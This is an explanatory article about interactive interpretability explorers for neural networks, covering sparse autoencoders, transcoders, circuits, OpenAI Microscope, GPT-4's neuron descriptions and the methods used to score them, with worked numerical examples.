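# Interactive explorers for the features and circuits of AI models

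## Features, circuits and what an explorer does

An interpretability explorer is an interactive tool, usually a website or a widget in a programming notebook, for browsing, searching and testing the internal parts of a trained neural network. Such tools exist because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, but developers cannot read the network's steps from the weights. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those steps in human terms. In 2020, OpenAI published Microscope, an early explorer for networks that process images. Most later explorers are for language models. Neuronpedia, an open-source site that the engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023, offered search over more than 50 million internal units by November 2026.

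### One prompt through a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym of this invented organisation with "DAG". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which here are mostly whole words, plus the bracket, a marker for capital letters and an "n". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

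Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers affect one another. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "dag" is a sum too, which is convenient for anyone building an explorer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum as one direct contribution from each part of each layer.

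A layer contains attention heads and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. To produce "DAG" after the bracket, the model needs information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which are several tokens back, and only attention can bring it forward. A head's QK circuit determines which positions it attends to, and its OV circuit determines what it copies from them. These are separate computations with separate weights.

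The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the neuron's activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so it outputs zero. In a language model, each neuron then scales its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

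### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

An explorer can't simply list a model's neurons, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

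The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, one active concept also looks like weak activity in several others. This interference stays low if each concept is rarely present, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rare, it represented more than two, with some interference. According to the paper, it is unclear how far this applies to real networks.

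Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which training favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The model has a single on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A to D. Exactly one holds at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token for A but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

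### Sparse autoencoders, with numbers

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, separate network, trained on a large store of the first one's activations, and it has far more hidden units than the activations have dimensions. Those hidden units are the features. For an activation vector $x$, the feature activations are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b)$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature (leaving out a constant term):

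$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, that grows with the total activation. The penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token.

Suppose, for example, that two neurons represent three concepts: citations with direction (1, 0), Korean text with (0, 1) and HTTP requests with (1, 1). Both neurons are polysemantic, since each fires for HTTP requests and one other concept. Let the encoder weights be (1, −1) for citations, (−1, 1) for Korean and (1, 1) for HTTP, with biases of 0, 0 and −2.

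| Neuron activations x | Citations | Korean | HTTP | Rebuilt x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (2.1, 0.1) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | (2.2, 0.2) |

Noise in the last row causes a small rebuilding error and a faint, meaningless HTTP activation. The third row has a more serious ambiguity. A passage with both citations and Korean text would also give (2, 2), and this autoencoder would register an HTTP request, because the penalty is 2.83 for one feature at 2 along a direction of length 1.41 and 4 for two features at 2 each. The method therefore relies on features rarely occurring together, which is the same condition that makes superposition useful.

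The full set of features from one autoencoder is called a dictionary, and real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one that splits 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used 6,144 features for vectors of 768 numbers and allowed only eight to be active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore be missing from the features a user can look up.

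### Transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations at one point in the network into a large set of rarely active features, but it does not show how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder uses nearly the same formulas and the same kind of features, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues for transcoders on the basis of generality. An experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames, located before the MLP, helps activate a feature after it. The experiment can't show whether the same happens on other inputs, where the surname feature might fire while the later one stays off. A transcoder's weights are the same for every input, so a researcher can read the general relation between the two features from them.

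A transcoder imitates an MLP, but it may compute the right output differently. To measure part of the gap between imitation and original, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of their own layer's MLP and all later ones. The largest version gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy ones. Researchers also disagree about how much transcoder features differ from neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) contends that many are "neurons in disguise".

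Features are more useful once their connections are known. A circuit is a set of units, and the weighted links between them, that performs part of the model's computation. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced three main paths. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter in its correct position. Those feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise the logit for "DAG". Other features that are active inside acronyms generally also raise it. "National" has little direct effect. The researchers suspect that it mostly influences where attention heads attend, which their method does not explain.

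### Firing on a concept and causing an output

Most of what an explorer displays is correlation. A unit fires on certain passages, and a person or a language model names what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues carefully tested what one feature in their smallest dictionary responds to. It fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python function, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero, which ruled out a detector of typos in code. The label "errors in code" fits all of these results, but the tests only show when the feature is active, not whether the model uses it.

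To find that out, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. Ablation switches a unit off, and steering adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. In the two-neuron example, ablating the HTTP feature on the third row subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from the activations, and steering it up by 3 adds (3, 3). When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a high value on correct code, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that was not there. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier in which removing one unit that responds to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

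Neither intervention is conclusive. Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction can push the output towards the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature contributes at ordinary strength. Ablation is closer to the ordinary case, but if it changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information. Circuits from a transcoder need an extra step, because their links describe the transcoder's imitation of the model and the intervention has to be made on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects generally matched their diagrams qualitatively, with some deviations.

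Even as evidence of correlation, the standard display is one-sided, because it puts the top-activating examples first, and a feature's description is most likely to look right on those. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features. Strong activations fitted the descriptions closely, and weak ones fitted less well. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A list of passages on which the bridge feature fired leaves out any passage about the bridge on which it didn't fire.

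### An offline job, a front end and a live server

Explorers have to present this material for thousands of units without making people wait, so most prepare it in advance. In Neuronpedia's published code, for example, an offline job runs the model over a fixed set of texts, records when each feature fires, and saves the strongest examples and some statistics to a database. The sample settings in Neuronpedia's instructions for adding a dictionary use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all, and the run takes from half an hour to a few hours.

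The front end is the website, which reads from the database, so a feature page can open without a model running. The example feature on Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page has a description, the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most, activation statistics and the top-activating examples. Language models write many of the descriptions and score some of them.

The third part is a live server that keeps the model and its dictionary in memory, so that the explorer can respond to anything the user makes up. The user types a sentence and sees which tokens activate the feature, or steers the feature and reads what the model then writes. This is the expensive part, because each model needs its own server instance. Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that outside developers can keep the front end and plug in another server. Kerrigan and colleagues fitted a smaller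 version of the whole setup into a notebook widget, with examples from a prior pass over the dataset and a box for new text.

Stored examples depend on the texts that somebody chose, and a feature that fires once in ten million tokens will probably have no examples in a sample of three million. A list of examples also leaves out misses, where the supposed concept is present but the feature doesn't fire. A user can look for these only in the live box, by writing a passage about the concept and checking whether the feature fires.

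### Too many features to read

About 65% of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million. Looking at each of these for one minute would take a person 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work, and they come from only one layer of one 2024 model. Templeton and colleagues call exploring features at this scale an important open problem and say they do not solve it. Kerrigan and colleagues have the same difficulty with their 6,144 features.

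The features that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet do not cover everything the model knows. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Concepts that were rare in the training text tended to have no feature. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

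People usually search an explorer's descriptions for a word, sort its features by some statistic, or start with a prompt and look only at the features it activates. They rarely browse in order. In Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, starting with a prompt reduces the number of features to read from 12 million to fewer than 300 for an average token.

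## OpenAI Microscope and pictures of image-model neurons

OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, is a collection of pictures of the neurons in image classifiers. It shows the networks' own neurons, not features found by a sparse autoencoder. According to Feucht and Bau, Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009 that researchers study a neuron by computing the input that activates it most, and Microscope's main pictures use this method. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used it to make readable pictures of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The paper's appendix, where readers could click through the units of layers 3a to 5b, was a small forerunner of Microscope.

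InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations rather than a single number. Researchers call the whole map a channel, a unit or, more loosely, a neuron. They identify each one by layer and number, so 3b:379 is unit 379 in layer 3b.

### From noise to a picture

Feature visualization runs training in reverse, in a sense: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation (the gradient), and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. With $a(x)$ for the neuron's average activation over all positions in image $x$, each step is

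$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(T(x))$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $T$ is a small random change to the image, such as a shift or rotation.

Without $T$ or some other constraint, the result is usually noise. The neuron fires strongly, but the image is full of fine, meaningless patterns that do not occur in photographs. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip or pool positions, which leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes three remedies:

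- Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes the noise but also weakens real edges.
- Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after a small change.
- Searching only among images that a second, generative network can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but it becomes unclear what came from the neuron and what from the generator.

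For most of their pictures, the researchers ran 2,560 steps and randomly changed the image at each one, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes reduced noise, and the researchers reduced it further by adjusting the image's spatial frequencies instead of its raw pixels.

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images have an advantage over photographs from a dataset, because photographs mix what activates a neuron with things that merely accompany it. Dog photographs usually contain eyes, fur and snouts together, so a set of them can't show which of these matters. In a synthetic image, the procedure added each element because that element raised the activation. This advantage is real, but the constraints on the procedure weaken it because they also shape the picture.

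A single picture can also mislead. The picture for unit 4a:143 showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

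### A page for every neuron

Microscope applied this method to every significant layer and neuron of several networks that interpretability researchers often study. OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reports millions of images covering nine networks, including AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest), InceptionV1 and ResNet v2.

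The site presented each network as a graph whose nodes were layers, each containing hundreds of units, according to InfoQ (2020). For each unit, users could see a synthetic picture, the dataset images that made it fire strongly, and plots of its response to families of artificial images. OpenAI had computed all this beforehand, which can take hundreds of GPU hours per network. Microscope lacked the live server that later explorers use, so users could not try new images.

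The Microscope's main contribution was a stable link for each neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a claim that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. A reader who doubted this could open the three neurons' pages in seconds, without working out which of five versions of InceptionV1 the claim was about. The Next Web (2020) reported that OpenAI described the Microscope's main value on the site as "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison.

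The links were especially useful for Circuits, a series of essays in the online journal *Distill* that tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series a month before Microscope's release. OpenAI also credits fast browsing with the unexpected discovery of early neurons that fire when one side of their view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background, but they also fire at such changes where there is no object boundary, according to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later essay in the series.

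People browsing the neurons also found polysemantic ones, such as unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found part of the explanation by tracing the car detector in layer 4c. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This was an early description of superposition in a real network. In 2026, Cammarata returned to the same model to argue about how common polysemantic neurons are.

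### The curve detectors, from a glance to a rebuilt circuit

The most thorough investigation in the series concerned ten neurons in layer 3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concentrated on one of them, 3b:379. Its synthetic picture shows a curve at one orientation, even when the procedure rewards variety. The photographs that activate it most also contain such curves, but many show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs could mistake it for a clock detector.

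The researchers looked beyond the top examples. Images with weaker activations had curves that were too flat or slightly tilted, and images near zero tended to have straight lines. Images with the lowest values before the ReLU had curves facing another way. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Nearly all the images with strong activations were curves.

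However, the neuron rarely fires strongly. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases did not look like curves to Cammarata. When cases are weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, because a closer look at what drove the neuron often revealed a faint curve that the labeller had missed. This is plausible, but it means that the researchers used evidence from the network to overrule the human labels that were supposed to test it.

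Drawn curves avoid that problem because their shape is known. The researchers varied the curves' orientation and radius. Curves like the one in the synthetic picture produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but sharp angles activated the neuron less than rounded ones. The researchers also found a weakness, since some barely visible changes to the drawings moved the activation by several standard deviations.

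These tests concern when the neuron fires. To explain how it detects a curve, Olah and colleagues examined its inputs, which include simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Each simple detector connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. The positive weights form an arc if the two detectors respond to curves of the same orientation, and the arc has that orientation too. If they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a matching detector has an activation of 2 at each of five positions along the arc, where each weight is 0.5. This adds 5 to the later neuron's input. An opposing detector with an activation of 2 at one of those positions and a weight of −0.5 subtracts 1. So the later neuron fires when many short pieces of curve line up.

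The grid is a simplification because it multiplies the weights of two successive steps and ignores a ReLU between them. The researchers also did not understand the role of many smaller weights. To test their explanation, they set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that this network's artificial curve neurons responded much like the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm they read from the weights is therefore enough to produce roughly this behaviour, though the unexplained weights could still matter in the original network.

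The team expected studying the curve family to take a week, but it took months. InceptionV1 has roughly seven thousand units, so for nearly all of them, Microscope users had only the pictures to interpret them from.

### Can people predict a neuron from its pictures?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthetic images or photographs better help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. The synthetic images were made by the 2017 method. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did the opposite, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they answered about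 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating image to learn from, accuracy fell to about 64% and 73%, respectively.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. I think this is right for an explorer's users, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at separating causes from correlates, which was the original argument for them.

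The same group tested this next in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a greyish square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole face should do well at this task.

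The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw one kind of reference image. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 66–67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs. Without reference images, it was 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible would have scored about 63%. The synthetic images gave people a little information about causes, but no more than photographs did.

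Both studies used only InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. For every model, participants were more accurate with photographs (about 80%) than with synthetic images. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

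In a harder version of the task, run on two of the models, the researchers kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. This result is more worrying for explorers in general, because someone who understands a unit's strongest examples may know little about its behaviour even slightly below them. The labelling of 3b:379 showed a similar pattern, with clear curves among the strongest activations and a much more mixed set lower down.

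### The case for the pictures

Olah and colleagues, the Circuits researchers, had defended their approach before these results appeared. They proposed using synthetic pictures together with dataset examples. In their view, the picture establishes that a pattern causes the neuron to fire, while the examples show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it has a second meaning. They also argued that user studies should not be the only standard, because a claim about a circuit is falsifiable. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

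Cammarata and colleagues also write that reading the pictures is "a bit of a skill". There is little experimental evidence for this. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, and the two lead researchers of the 2021 study scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than their online participants. Mixing synthetic images and photographs did not help in that study either.

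However, participants spent seconds on each question and could not draw a curve, inspect a weight or look at weaker activations. The curve-detector work relied on all of these, so the experiments don't count against it, but they do count against the more casual claim in *Curve Detectors* that one can usually understand a neuron family's main function at a glance. A glance was enough for curves, but curves are unusually simple, and the researchers needed the longer investigation to know that their first impression was right.

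### Explorers for vision models after Microscope

OpenAI planned to add models and techniques to Microscope within months of the release. Its announcement still links to the site, but the site may no longer work or be maintained.

Several smaller projects offer parts of what Microscope did, each for one model. An InceptionV1 microscope on Hugging Face pairs each neuron's synthetic picture with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most. It also crops each photograph to the region most responsible for the activation, which helps with the clock problem. Its notes describe the pictures as evidence, not definitive labels. Shin's *Feature Visualization*, a playground named after the 2017 article, reproduces the article's method for more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. Users can choose between single positions, channels, whole layers and output classes.

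The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* contains top-activating photographs and synthetic pictures for neurons in a version of CLIP, a later OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Its files are meant for other interpretability tools to display. CLIP neurons are harder to explain with pictures alone. Feucht and Bau describe one for Spider-Man, and such a neuron can represent a character across photographs, drawings and written words.

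## OpenAI's neuron viewer and machine-written descriptions

Microscope's users had to look at the pictures and decide for themselves what a neuron responded to. Three years later, OpenAI tried to automate that step for a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write and grade a short description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, has 307,200 of these neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. The team released the descriptions in May 2023, along with the neuron viewer, a website for browsing them.

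### The viewer

For each neuron, the viewer showed GPT-4's description, the description's score, and text passages with tokens coloured by the neuron's activation. According to the project's documentation, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the released data include top-activating passages, passages from several lower ranges of activation, and a completely random sample. A user can therefore check whether a description still fits when the neuron fires weakly.

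The data also include the tokens with the highest average activation and the neurons in other layers with the strongest connections. The researchers calculated each connection's strength by multiplying the earlier neuron's output weights by the later neuron's input weights. This covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so two neurons that interact through an attention head may not appear in each other's lists.

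In August 2023, the team reported that, because of a bug, it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that GPT-2's neurons use. For GPT-2 small, the stored activations were off by a median of 0.009, and by more than 0.17 in one case in a thousand. These errors probably changed few descriptions.

### How GPT-4 wrote and graded a description

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 on which it fired most strongly. They gave GPT-4 tokens from these texts with the neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. Texts that activated the neuron strongly led to better descriptions than random texts.

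To grade the description, the researchers gave it to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, together with a text but without the real activations. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation on every token, using a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

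Suppose a neuron fires on "Monday" and more weakly on the word after it, and GPT-4 has described the neuron as responding to days of the week.

| | The | shop | opens | on | Monday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 70 / √(66 × 83.3), or about 0.94, although the description is wrong about six of the seven days. Adding the sentence "It closes on Friday" to the test lowers the correlation over all ten tokens to 0.60, because the simulator predicts 10 on "Friday" and the real activation is 0. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes a counterexample.

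Bills and colleagues also had a causal score, the ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output probabilities changed. For comparison, they fixed the neuron at its average activation and measured the change. The score is one minus the first change divided by the second. For example, if the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 and the average by 0.008, the score is 0.75. This score is closer to what a user wants to know, but it takes a lot of compute. The researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

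### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to models larger than GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, on a test that mixed top-activating and random texts.

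A low score can come from a bad description, a weak simulator, or a neuron that no short description fits. All three seem to have contributed. People were better than GPT-4 at both describing neurons and simulating them. To test whether the neurons were also part of the problem, the researchers searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the original neurons. Superposition would predict this result. However, the search optimised the same score that the researchers reported, so 0.718 probably overstates how well the descriptions fit.

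The scores were still useful for finding neurons to study more closely. The researchers compared GPT-4's descriptions with a simple lookup table of each token's average activation. If the table did badly for a neuron, that neuron had to depend on context. The comparison led them to neurons that respond to similes.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

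### Cheaper scores and trained describers

Neuronpedia offers a version of the method that Lin adapted, and its users have applied it to units in GPT-OSS-20B, a much later OpenAI model, with the small model GPT-5-nano writing the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders made the cost of grading descriptions a bigger problem, because they produce millions of features. In July 2024, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI estimated that simulation scoring for a million features would cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini or $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group's two alternatives, detection and fuzzing, would each cost about $125 with GPT-4o mini or $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

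Both alternatives give the language model a simpler task than making a prediction for every token. In detection, the model is given the description and a few passages, and picks out those in which the feature is active. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages for each feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages where it did not fire. In fuzzing, all the passages activate the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the model has to identify the correctly marked ones. A description that captures only the general topic might do well on detection but badly on fuzzing.

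The average of the two scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. This is reasonable agreement, though simulation is not a reliable standard either. In fuzzing, the scoring model mostly failed to identify the wrongly marked passages.

EleutherAI also found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were too narrow. Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range were more accurate for weaker activations. This fix is easy to make, and Neuronpedia's feature pages also include weaker examples.

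Descriptions that are too broad are harder to catch. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain the word in other contexts, so detection may not reveal the mistake. An alternative is to have a language model write passages from the description, then check whether the feature fires on them. When EleutherAI tried this, a significant fraction of the descriptions led to no passages that activated the feature, though this may have been partly due to the model that wrote them.

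Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier method of this kind, Summarize and Score. Its developers tested it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. It recovered 88% of the descriptions, but only about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the texts. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the example texts came from the same dataset as the correct descriptions.

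The research lab Transluce instead trained a model to write better descriptions. This explainer wrote many candidate descriptions of each neuron, a simulator scored them, and the explainer learned from the best ones. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists this work among those that describe the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, with example texts from chatbot conversations and web pages. This training makes good descriptions easier to produce, but it can't correct faults in the simulation score, because that score determines what the explainer learns. Feldhus and Kopf also criticize simulation in general because a high score might reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at guessing.

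### The interpretability illusion

All of these methods start from texts that somebody chose, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the choice can matter. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset:

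- On Quora, its top-activating examples asked about the meaning of songs.
- In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were sentences that began with a date.
- In the novels, they were sentences in which a character took something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Someone who had only one of these datasets could have written a confident description, and it would have failed on the other two.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction in activation space, or randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The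 result for random directions is a problem for anyone who browses top examples, since there is no reason to expect a random direction to stand for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets and partly to BERT. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest sentences tend to resemble each other whatever the direction means. Some directions carry information, but often only within one dataset. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron in 27.0% of cases in the novels and 22.7% in the first Wikipedia set, but in only 7.4% in both.

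These "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector, not hidden units in an MLP, so the figures may not apply to GPT-2 XL or to the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the recommendation to check a hypothesis on several datasets applies to any explorer. GPT-4 described GPT-2 XL's neurons using text from a single collection of web pages.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of GPT-4's most successful descriptions, the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description. A manual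 check found that over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the items that fitted its description (the precision), and 50% of the items it fired on fitted the description (the recall). One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and also fired in one about Philadelphia.

Such descriptions could score above 0.8 because the original test was small. It used ten passages for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the description can get a perfect score even though its precision is only 50%.

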